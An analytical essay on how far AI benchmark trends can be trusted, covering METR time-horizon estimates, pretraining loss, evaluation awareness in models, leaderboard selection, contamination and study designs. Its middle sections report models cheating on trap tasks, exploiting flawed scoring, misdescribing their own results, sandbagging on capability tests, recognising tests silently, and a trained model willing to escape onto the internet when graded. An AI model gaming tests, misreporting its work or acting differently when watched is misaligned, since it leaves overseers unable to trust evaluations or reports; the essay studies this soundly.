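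METR (2026) used this paired method when it changed the software that runs its tests. It ran five models on the same tasks under the old and new software. The separate intervals for the OpenAI model o3 overlapped almost completely (49 to 171 minutes under the old software and 39 to 150 under the new), yet in the paired test o3 scored significantly higher under the old software, as did GPT-4o. A change of software could therefore slightly distort a trend line even if the models had not changed.

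### From scores to a trend

The intervals for o3 are in minutes because METR converts a model's scores into a time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

In the first stage, METR fits a curve to each model's results. The chance of success on a task that takes people time t is

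p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the time horizon and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, a model succeeds at 82 per cent of one-hour tasks, 50 per cent of 12-hour tasks and 30 per cent of 48-hour tasks. In the second stage, METR plots the logarithm of h against each model's release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on that scale means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals.

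The 2025 paper found a doubling about every seven months from 2019. In January 2026 METR enlarged the test from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated 14 models. The doubling time since 2019 was similar, at 196 days, but since 2024 it was 89 days. Since 2023 it was 131 days, or a little over four months, with an interval of 107 to 161 days, compared with 165 days on the old tasks. Most of the models were the same in both calculations, so much of the difference between 131 and 165 days came from the choice of tasks. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55 per cent, which made the trend steeper.

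The first sign that the horizon was growing faster, a doubling every three to five months since 2024, came from only six models. Suppose that six models appear at equal intervals over a year, that the horizon really doubles every four months, and that each model typically lies half a doubling above or below the trend. A 95 per cent interval for the doubling time would run from about 2.6 to 8.9 months, which includes the old doubling time of seven months. Twelve models over two years would narrow the interval to between 3.4 and 4.8 months. Running the same tasks again on the original six models would hardly narrow it.

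Large errors in individual points can have little effect on a long trend. One of the paper's main authors makes this argument in a METR post, and regards the slope as the important result and any single model's horizon as imprecise. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. That is 7.7 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.6 months. The doubling time would be 5.2 months if the true figure for Opus 4.6 were 6 hours, and 4.0 months if it were 24 hours.

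The same error matters much more over a short period. From o3, at about two hours in April 2025, to Opus 4.6 ten months later, the horizon doubled every 3.8 months. If the horizon for Opus 4.6 were 6 hours, the doubling time would be 6.2 months, and if it were 24 hours, the doubling time would be 2.7 months. One badly measured model can therefore make progress look as if it has recently accelerated when it hasn't, or hide a real acceleration.

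### When the tasks run out

A test can locate a model's limit only if it includes both tasks the model can do and tasks it cannot. As models improved, METR ran short of tasks they could not do. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That interval spans three and a half doublings, or about two years of progress at the original rate. The METR post says its writer had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

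The January update added tasks, raising the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which helped narrow the interval for Opus 4.5 to between 2 hours 50 minutes and 12 hours 9 minutes. But people had completed only five of those 31 tasks under timed conditions, and METR estimated how long the rest would take. Opus 4.6 then solved some of the hardest tasks, and its interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration of those months might be real or a statistical artefact.

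With so few tasks near the limit, the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. METR's March analysis recalculated the horizon for Opus 4.6 as if the model had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's results, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The curve assumes almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there make its slope gentler. This moves the 50 per cent point towards longer tasks, and there were no tasks longer than 30 hours to pull it back.

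Other defensible choices also lowered the figure. Fitting different curves cut recent horizons by up to 35 per cent. Leaving out publicly available tasks cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40 per cent, to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because of a few research tasks on which it did very well. Allowing for errors in the human times cut it by perhaps 25 to 40 per cent. Nearly all the resulting estimates fall within the published interval, and the author still considered the selection of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. But most of these changes lower the estimates and affect the newest models most, so they would flatten the end of the trend as well as widen its error bars.

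By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises *MIT Technology Review* coverage, reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks and that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models did less well on tasks requiring judgment. For example, METR staff asked them to design new AI evaluations and considered none of the results useful. A trend measured on programs that a computer can check may be quite accurate and still describe only part of what people mean by AI progress.

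### Different curves through the same points

Even if the scores were perfectly accurate, an analyst would have to choose the shape of the trend. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an independent reanalysis, fitted four shapes to METR's results. It used a model from educational testing in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. All four shapes fitted about equally well. The table shows when each curve reaches a 50 per cent success rate on tasks that take a person a month, and on tasks that take 125 years, a threshold associated with fully automated coding in one well-known forecast.

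| Shape of growth | One-month tasks (95% interval) | 125-year tasks (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic, so doublings get faster | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
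| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

Each interval depends on its own curve being correct, so none of them covers the uncertainty about the curve's shape. The three growing curves reach the nearer threshold up to ten months apart and the further one up to two and a half years apart. The data neither support nor contradict the view that progress will level off.

METR staff replied that the reanalysis had left out models from before 2023, and the earlier results would probably favour steady exponential growth or something slightly faster. The author added them, and the four curves still fitted about equally well. Using older data raises Keynes's problem again, because the early models improved at a different rate.

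A stricter way to compare curves is to test how well each predicts results that the analyst held back. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* did this for four measures of progress. Three showed an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and on these, separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. On the fourth, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their recent training on that kind of work. The acceleration may therefore be real but limited to the tasks that developers trained for.

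### A break in 2026?

Pretraining loss measures progress without a set of tasks that models can eventually all solve. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text, called a token, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported this loss on the company's own code for 13 of its models, starting with GPT-3.5. The loss fell from about 0.91 for GPT-4 to about 0.76 for a 2026 model. With natural logarithms, this means that the typical probability the models gave to the correct next token rose from 40 to 47 per cent.

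*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), fitted two connected straight lines to these figures, leaving out OpenAI's internal model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. This looks like a structural break, too large to dismiss as ordinary scatter. But the steeper line covers less than a year, and searching the data for a break date makes it more likely to find a break by chance.

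The contrast also depends on what came before. The blogger Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. From GPT-4 to the model at 0.76, the average fall was about 0.04 a year, which is twice the slope before the break rather than seven times. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated research at once. If so, the fast line partly reflects a backlog of research, and the fall should slow once OpenAI has used it up. OpenAI mostly credits long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent automation by AI, although it says that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models.

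The measurement is also in doubt. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect the comparison, and the amount of unseen text was small. Zvi thinks these problems are unlikely to explain the bend. A more basic limit is that the loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that teaches models to solve problems and write code after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) notes this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but considers the loss useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the loss hardly moved while the time horizon grew from about 4 minutes to about 6 hours. A sudden fall in the loss is therefore poor evidence of an equally sudden change in what models can do.

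A second apparent break is in Anthropic's internal data, which the company let METR examine in the autumn of 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that the company's index of test results had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but stressed that this share was very uncertain. These findings depended heavily on a few unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi grants that someone with only the public models could see a single jump and otherwise no change of pace.

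*nostalgebraist's Shortform* suggests another cause. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed a similar change only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and Anthropic's speedup could come from the same change in training, made later. A chart that shows only the best model from any company at each date hides this, because it follows OpenAI for a while and then Anthropic. Plotting the companies separately makes the explanation easier to see but leaves even fewer points in each series.

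### Past forecasts and outcomes

Despite these weaknesses, simple trends have predicted METR's results reasonably well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025. A reader of the original paper who expected the horizon to double every seven months would have predicted about 3.3 hours for the best model a year later, while doubling every four months would have given 8 hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a lower limit of 5 hours. METR's lowest adjusted estimate, which uses only private tasks and allows for errors in the human times, was about 5 hours, still above the seven-month forecast. The hint of acceleration from six models was statistically weak, but it turned out to be right.

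Forecasts based on judgment have also been too low. Zvi notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's figure for Anthropic is higher, but it measures the overall pace of improvement, not only AI's contribution to it.

Forecasts about ordinary work have done worse. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the benchmark trend with records of how AI companies' own staff use AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, he puts the horizon at about 16 minutes for work inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. Extending METR's trend gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long. The original *AI 2027* scenario, published in 2025, overshot by a factor of more than 100. This is a harsh test of the scenario, which concerned benchmark-style tasks and expected real work to be harder, but many readers took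 such charts as forecasts of real work.

Naam also argues that real-world horizons are growing much more slowly than forecast, but whether they are depends on the success rate one chooses. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, agents' success rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to the middle of each range gives a 50 per cent horizon that grew from about 51 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes, doubling every five months. That is close to the benchmark trend, though at a much lower level. But the fitted curve also became flatter, so the 80 per cent horizon grew only from about 13 to 16 minutes. This is a rough calculation from four percentages, and the 80 per cent figures lie well outside the range of the data. Even so, a researcher who can retry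 failed attempts would see a great deal of progress over those seven months, while a manager deciding what to delegate without checking would see little.

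## Do AI systems behave differently when tested?

A trend in AI scores describes real progress only if the test measures every model in the same way. Models and developers can both react to a test in ways that prevent this. A model may recognise the test and act differently than in real use. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness", whether or not the model mentions it. Developers may also train and select models for what a test measures, so that scores rise faster than the ability or good conduct it is meant to track, as Goodhart's law suggests.

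### From one version to the next

Researchers can ask one fixed version of an AI model the same question 500 times from the same starting point. Unless the model can keep notes between sessions, earlier runs have no effect on later ones, whereas a pupil who sits the same test twice may remember it. Researchers can also change one sentence of the question and run everything again. This lets them measure how a single version reacts to a test far more precisely than they could for a person or a school.

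Reactions to testing usually build up between versions of a model. People publish test questions, results and articles about how models behaved, and some of this text enters the training data of later models. Developers also see where a model scored badly and change how they train the next one. In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, Cam (2026) suggests that developers filter descriptions of particular tests and oversight methods out of the training data. One of the post's examples is GLM-5.3, which reasoned, without prompting, about how its actions could change its later behaviour through training. Cam acknowledges that the case for filtering still relies heavily on intuition and conceptual arguments.

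Training can also unintentionally make a model more likely to recognise tests. Hobbhahn reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2 per cent early in one training run to 20.6 per cent late in the run. OpenAI found that its models reasoned more about grading and oversight as it trained them to be more capable. This effect changes later scores, whether or not it counts as reactivity in Harel's sense.

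### Warnings in tests and in real work

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models behaved worse in a safety test than in real use. People who worry about evaluation awareness usually expect the opposite. The two OpenAI researchers studied whether agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, heeded the warnings and restrictions they came across. They compared the test with similar situations in anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae.

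The models could often tell tests from real use. In their written reasoning, they mentioned being evaluated in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test runs, depending on the model, and in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real cases. Real use therefore includes some test behaviour too. In earlier research described in The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, nine leading models all guessed "test" too often.

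Mistaking the test's purpose seems to have been a bigger problem than recognising the test. The overall success rate was 46.1 per cent, rising to 61.3 per cent when a model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings and falling to 22.8 per cent when it thought the test was about resisting prompt injection. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in a file or web page to hijack an agent that reads it. A warning in a file can look like such an instruction, so an agent that suspects a trick has a reason to ignore the warning.

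Those figures alone could mislead, because the runs in which a model guessed wrongly may have contained more confusing warnings. So Hsu and Arnesen also changed what they told the models. Telling them only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them the correct purpose shifted success substantially in one direction, and telling them a wrong purpose shifted it substantially in the other.

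The experiment is good evidence that the supposed purpose affects behaviour within the test. It is weaker evidence that this explains the gap between behaviour in the test and in real use, because the researchers could match the two only approximately. For example, if warnings are clearer in real work than in the test, models would heed them more often there even if they never recognised a test. The gaps were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose, but with only six models, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant. All six models also came from the same developer and took the same test, so the consistent direction of the gap is weaker evidence than six independent results would be.

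OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that evaluation awareness could lead the company to overestimate or underestimate misbehaviour, but that models with better scores on this test still tended to do better in real use. That supports using the test for rough comparisons, but not for close ones. Suppose one model scores 60 per cent on the test and another scores 50. If the first has the study's smallest gap between test and real-use results and the second has the largest, their success rates in real use are about 70 and 87 per cent, so the second model does better.

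### A reminder that reduced cheating

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 behaved better when told it was being tested, which is the reaction people usually fear. In an informal test, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave it a task containing a forbidden shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions began with "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The same sentence lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 per cent.

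This was a few days' work on one task with one added sentence, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. The sentence also both announces a test and hints at its purpose, by saying that the benchmark measures behaviour. In the OpenAI study, the purpose was what mattered. A sentence saying that the benchmark measured speed might have had a different effect.

Other results in the post suggest that Fable 5.2 had not simply become more honest. It cheated in about 10 per cent of runs across similar traps, against about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. But when peralice gave it an ordinary programming task with flawed scoring, it exploited the flaws. It also misdescribed the numbers in its own code in some of its answers to the trap tasks. Overall, peralice thought it lied and overclaimed about as often as Opus 5.5.

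Training can also teach a model to behave worse when it expects to be graded. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Richard Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the most flawed graded tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model then cheated freely on graded tasks. In ordinary conversations, like the normal version, it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. But it would do such things if the instructions said that its work would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. A safety test that looked like an ordinary conversation would not have revealed this behavior.

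A test can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is in real use. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, describes a third possibility from Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report. A model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, perhaps to improve its chances of release. Researchers call this sandbagging. The score would then understate the model's abilities and therefore its risk.

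### Recognition and purpose

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) covers 37 models that anyone can download, more than any of the other studies. Most are much smaller than the leading commercial systems. The researchers first asked each model to tell test conversations from real ones. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test conversation as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5. Twenty-four models did better than chance. The best scored 0.714, while people had scored 0.819 in earlier work.

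Many of the models were partly recognising the format of benchmark questions, which tends to be standard. The researchers therefore used prompts that put real requests in this format and test questions in casual wording. The best score then fell to 0.622, and two models that had done well before fell to about chance. A model can react to a benchmark's format without being able to recognise tests more generally.

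Nayan and colleagues also gave 35 of the models 200 harmful requests and varied a few words around them. On average the models complied with 18.0 per cent of the plain requests, 13.2 per cent when the prompt said that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2 per cent when it said that the situation was real. Nayan and colleagues warn that test scores overstate how safely models behave in real use, but this comparison doesn't show that, since the models were about equally cautious under both framings. Telling a model that a situation is real also differs from using it in a real situation, and the statement may itself suggest a test.

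Calling a request hypothetical raised compliance by 30.1 points in one model, Qwen2-7B, but the average across all 35 models hardly changed. An average can hide large reactions in individual models. The results also depended on how the answers were scored. Of 140 framing effects, 21 were statistically significant when another AI model judged the answers, but only one was when the researchers searched them for typical words of refusal.

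Models do not seem to change their behaviour in one standard way when they recognise a test, so an analyst cannot use a single awareness score to decide how far to adjust a result. Nayan and colleagues tested 15 correlations between their measures of detection, behaviour and control, and only one was significant. One reason may be that the effect depends on the kind of test the model suspects. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) gave 55 harmful requests to Qwen3-32B, 500 times each, having chosen requests that had prompted a lot of talk about testing. The model complied 57.3 per cent of the time when its reasoning suggested that someone was testing its abilities, and 25.2 per cent of the time when its reasoning suggested a safety test. The 95 per cent interval for the difference is 20 to 42 points.

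This agrees with the OpenAI study, although the requests, models and behaviour were different. The evidence that the stated purpose caused the difference is less clear. When Zhuang and Aranguri inserted sentences about a test's purpose into the model's reasoning, its compliance changed, but the paper is inconsistent about which sentences raised it and which lowered it. They also cut the reasoning off just before the model stated a purpose and let the model continue from there. In 66 per cent of the continuations, it stated the same kind of purpose again. The request and the earlier reasoning may therefore have determined the supposed purpose, and perhaps the behaviour too, before the model stated it.

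Counting such statements will also miss some awareness. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that most of the downloadable models it examined almost never mentioned a test, and warns that monitoring what models write will miss any awareness they act on silently. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a 2026 review, describes Anthropic's Mythos acting as if it recognised a test without showing this in its written reasoning. Anthropic's Risk Report acknowledges that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, which would weaken the evidence from behaviour in tests.

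Whether a model recognizes a test depends partly on the test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper, compared traditional tests with simulations of real use. Models identified the simulations as evaluations about as often as they identified real use that way, which was not true of the traditional tests. OpenAI warns that this may not last, because an inconsistent reply from a simulated tool can reveal that the setting is artificial, and later models may notice clues that earlier ones missed.

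### How developers adapt

Even if no model could recognise a test, scores could mislead because developers know which tests the public watches. One such test is Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies could try several private versions there and publish only the result they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

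Choosing the highest of many scores exaggerates quality even if nobody tries to deceive. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 points. The highest score will on average be about 20 points too high, enough to predict that the version would win 53 per cent of votes against an opponent that is actually just as good. A developer that submits only one version does not get this advantage. Scoring the chosen version only on new votes would remove the error, because the luck that got it chosen would not carry over.

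Fresh votes do not help if a developer has tailored a version of its model to the voters. In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation ranked second on the Arena. The version Meta released for download later ranked around 32nd. The first score may have accurately measured how much Arena users liked the tuned version, but it was a poor guide to the one people could download.

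Another problem is contamination, in which test questions or close copies of them enter a model's training data, so that the model can partly recall the answers. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Hugh Zhang, Jeff Da and colleagues (2024) wrote roughly 1,200 new problems to match a popular test whose questions were public. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Scores tended to fall more for models that were more likely to reproduce the old questions word for word, as one would expect from memorisation. But the leading models' scores fell little or not at all, so contamination could account for only a small part of their progress in arithmetic.

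### The image tests that researchers rebuilt

Image recognition has a longer history of the same problem. For years, researchers chose designs by their scores on the same public test images, from collections such as ImageNet. Critics suspected that researchers had gradually fitted their designs to those images. To check, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019) collected new images, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and tested existing models on them.

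Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new ImageNet images and by 3 to 15 on a new version of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, but the models largely kept their rankings. If developers had mostly been fitting their models to the old images, as critics suspected, later gains should have shrunk on the new ones. Instead, each point gained on the old test went with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new test for ImageNet and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder.

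A careful copy of a test can still differ from the original in ways that are easy to mistake for overfitting. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced much of the fall in accuracy on the new ImageNet test set to how Recht and colleagues had chosen its images. Recht and colleagues had matched images by how often people agreed with the label, but they estimated those rates from a few answers per image, and errors in the estimates made the new set harder than intended. Correcting for this left only 3.6 of the original 11.7 points unexplained.

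The image results are strong evidence that a public test's rankings can remain useful after years of competition. They apply less well to language models. Developers of image classifiers normally trained them on a separate set of pictures, whereas a language model learns from large amounts of web text that may include the test itself. The classifiers also had no way to reason about who was testing them or why. Even when a test ranks models correctly, their scores may be too high or too low, which matters a great deal to a company deciding whether a model is safe enough to release.

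### Comparing successive models

In November 2026 Anthropic published advice on building safety tests. The company explained that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, "we mean that it scored better on a set of evals ..." (quoted by Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). A model could score better because it behaves better, is better at recognising the test, or reacts differently when it recognises it.

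Let u be the rate of misbehaviour when a model does not react to the test, a the share of runs in which awareness affects what it does, and d the average change in the rate in those runs. The measured rate is then

measured rate = u + a × d

A model can seem to misbehave less than its predecessor only because it reacts to being tested more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives estimates of how often this reaction occurs, taken from Anthropic's own audits. Investigators examined the models' internal workings and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 32 per cent of transcripts for Claude Opus 5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1, 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2. Suppose an old and a new model both misbehave 30 per cent of the time when they don't react to the test, and 10 per cent of the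 time when they do. If the old model reacts in 32 per cent of transcripts and the new one in 43 per cent, their measured rates of misbehaviour are 23.6 and 21.4 per cent. The new model would seem to misbehave less, although it behaves no better than the old one when neither reacts to the test.

The same arithmetic can hide an improvement when awareness of being tested makes results worse, as in the OpenAI study. Suppose a model heeds warnings 80 per cent of the time when it does not react to the test and 50 per cent when it does. For its successor, the figures are 85 and 55 per cent. If the first model reacts in 60 per cent of runs and the successor in 80 per cent, the test score falls from 62 to 61 per cent.

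The effect of awareness can also change between versions, as it seems to have done for the two Fable models.

| What the instructions said | Fable 5.1 cheated | Fable 5.2 cheated | Apparent improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about a benchmark | 57% | 34% | 23 points |
| The task was part of a benchmark | 53% | 7% | 46 points |

Adding one sentence doubled the apparent improvement. Neither figure necessarily matches the improvement in real use, because the models may sometimes have recognised the trap even without the sentence.

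Comparing only the runs in which neither model mentioned a test can still mislead. The comparison would still include runs in which a model recognised the test without saying so, and it would also change the mix of tasks. If the newer model mentions a test in all but the most natural-looking tasks, its remaining runs will come mainly from those tasks. They may offer fewer temptations to misbehave, which would make the newer model seem better behaved because it was judged on different tasks.

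Knowing how often awareness affects behaviour puts some limit on the error. If awareness changes the rate by at most 30 points, and by the same amount in both versions, a rise in a from 32 to 43 per cent can move the score by at most 3.3 points, so a 10-point fall in measured misbehaviour would be mostly real. But if the effect grew as it did between the Fable models, from a reduction of 4 points to one of 27, the same rise in a would produce an apparent improvement of about 10 points with no change in u. An analyst therefore needs to know the effect of awareness in each version as well as how often it occurs. According to cheema, Anthropic's published report on Mythos 5.2 gives little or no indication of the effect's direction or size.

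## Which study designs make the conclusions safer?

An analyst who suspects that a test changes behaviour can measure the change by randomly choosing who takes the test. Other designs hide the measurement, hold back data, or adjust an interval as results arrive. Each design replaces a doubtful assumption with one that is usually easier to defend, but several need far more data than a short series contains.

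### Randomising the measurement

Suppose researchers test every pupil, tutor a randomly chosen half, and later compare the two groups' examination results. Both groups took the first test, so its effect cancels out, but only if that effect is the same with tutoring as without. McCambridge, Kypri and Elbourne (2014), in *In randomization we trust?*, call this kind of assumption additivity and argue that it is doubtful in trials that try to change behaviour. It would fail here if the test showed pupils what they did not know and made them listen more closely to their tutors.

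The Solomon four-group design checks the assumption by randomising who takes the earlier test as well as who gets the tutoring. Suppose the pass rates are as follows.

| | Tutored | Not tutored | Effect of tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sat the earlier test | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Did not sit it | 53% | 48% | 5 points |

An ordinary trial would include only the pupils in the top row and report an effect of 10 points. A school that offers tutoring without the earlier test should expect 5 points.

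The design needs a lot of people. An ordinary trial needs about 770 pupils to detect the 10-point effect 80 per cent of the time. Detecting the 5-point difference between the two effects equally often takes about 12,400, because the difference is half as large and its estimate combines the random errors of four smaller groups. *Sports App Involvement and Core Literacy in Physical Education and Health* reports a trial that recruited 120 university students and ended with 25 to 29 in each group. A trial of that size can reliably detect a difference between the two effects only if it is at least about 1.1 standard deviations, far more than measurement usually causes.

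Analysts often test for this difference first and combine all four groups if it is not significant, as in *Testing an HPV Vaccine Decision Aid for 27- to 45-Year-Old Adults*. With 770 pupils, the significance test would miss the difference about nine times in ten. The combined estimate would be 7.5 points, which is wrong both for pupils who sat the earlier test and for those who did not. Reporting the two effects separately, with their wide intervals, would be safer.

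Real examples are few and inconsistent. McCambridge, Butor-Bhavsar and colleagues (2011), in *Can Research Assessments Themselves Cause Bias in Behaviour Change Trials?*, found ten usable studies. In one from Norway, training pupils to teach others about sex raised their own condom use by 19 percentage points if they had first answered an 80-item questionnaire, and lowered it by 9 if they had not. The 28-point gap has a 95 per cent interval of roughly 7 to 49, but one group had only 49 people and the gap was no longer significant after a year. In a study of cervical screening among Cherokee women, health education raised attendance by 6 points among those interviewed beforehand and by 13 among those who were not. This difference is in the opposite direction and could easily be due to chance.

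The Solomon design also leaves some reactions in place, because all four groups know they are in a study and all face the final measurement. In a survey with many rounds, researchers can do a little better by randomly choosing some people to join only in later rounds. If newcomers and earlier participants answer differently in the same round, and dropout has not made the groups different, earlier interviews probably caused the difference.

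The design is easy to use with AI models, because researchers can give a model the same request with and without a cue that it is being tested. The cheating rates for Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 formed a four-cell table of this kind, with model version in place of tutoring. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) gave four models 399 requests in six languages, each with five different introductions, and collected 47,880 answers. Compared with a plain introduction, announcing a scored safety evaluation raised refusals by 13.8 points for harmful requests and 3.9 points for harmless ones.

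Two of the other introductions helped to separate the effect of testing from that of monitoring. Saying that someone logged the answers for product improvement raised refusals of harmful requests by only 2.5 points. Saying instead that a safety team would review the logs raised them by a further 4.6 (3.6 to 5.7). But a model may suspect a test even after a plain introduction, in which case these figures understate its reaction. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) describes a design that deals with part of this problem by varying both whether a prompt names a classic psychology experiment and whether the material comes from the textbook or is an invented equivalent, such as strings of symbols in place of Asch's lines. The invented material is needed because a model might recognise Asch's lines even if the prompt doesn't name him.

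### Unobtrusive records and delayed publication

Researchers can avoid some reactions by using records that people do not think of as measurement, such as the sales records in the Kenyan study. They then have to assume only that people do not know or care about the records, rather than that people behave normally when watched. Hiding the measurements from participants can help even when they know they are being measured. If both groups in an exercise trial wear pedometers that show their step counts, both receive part of the treatment, and *Bias due to MEasurement Reactions In Trials to improve health (MERIT)* warns that the trial is likely to underestimate the treatment's effect.

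Unobtrusive records usually cover less than a survey, and collecting them without people's knowledge may be unethical. The people who keep the records can react too, as the police did when they reclassified crimes. For AI models, data from real use serve a similar purpose, and simulations like those in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* can too.

Delaying publication prevents people from reacting to the published results during the study, but they can still react to being measured. For example, an education ministry could record exam results for six years before releasing any. Parents couldn't use the figures to choose a school during that time, though schools could still coach pupils for the exams or prepare for the eventual release. The ministry would get six observations unaffected by publication, but parents would go without information they might reasonably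 demand.

A staggered release would be more informative, because if the ministry published results first in randomly chosen districts, it could compare them with the other districts in the same year, under the same examinations. Researchers can also measure how strong the feedback is by varying the published figures at random, as in the separate wheat markets. Delaying publication helps less with an AI test that developers run themselves, since they already know their scores.

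### Held-out samples and tasks

A held-out sample is a set of observations that an analyst sets aside while building a model and uses only to check it. The analyst can then test whether the model fits new data instead of assuming that it does. But a short series leaves few observations for this check. If a school holds out the last five of its 20 results and the correlation between consecutive results, ρ, is 0.6, those five provide only about as much information as 1.9 independent results.

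Reusing a held-out sample makes it a less reliable test. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated data in which 10,000 characteristics had no connection with a yes-or-no label, so no rule could predict the label correctly more than half the time. Their analyst had 10,000 cases for building a rule and 10,000 held-out cases. She kept the characteristics that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets. A rule based on 500 of these then seemed to be right 63 per cent of the time on the same held-out cases.

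By chance, each chosen characteristic has a correlation of about 0.015 with the label in the held-out cases. That is too small to notice, but 500 such correlations together shift the rule's score about a third of a standard deviation towards the right answer, which is enough to make the rule right in 63 per cent of those cases. On new cases, it would have been right at its true rate of 50 per cent.

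Dwork and colleagues proposed an algorithm that limits what the analyst learns from each check. If the result on the held-out cases is close to the original result, the algorithm reports only that the two are close. Otherwise it returns the held-out result with random noise added, and it stops returning results after a set number of these mismatches. The method suits data sets with thousands of cases and would not suit a school with five held-out years.

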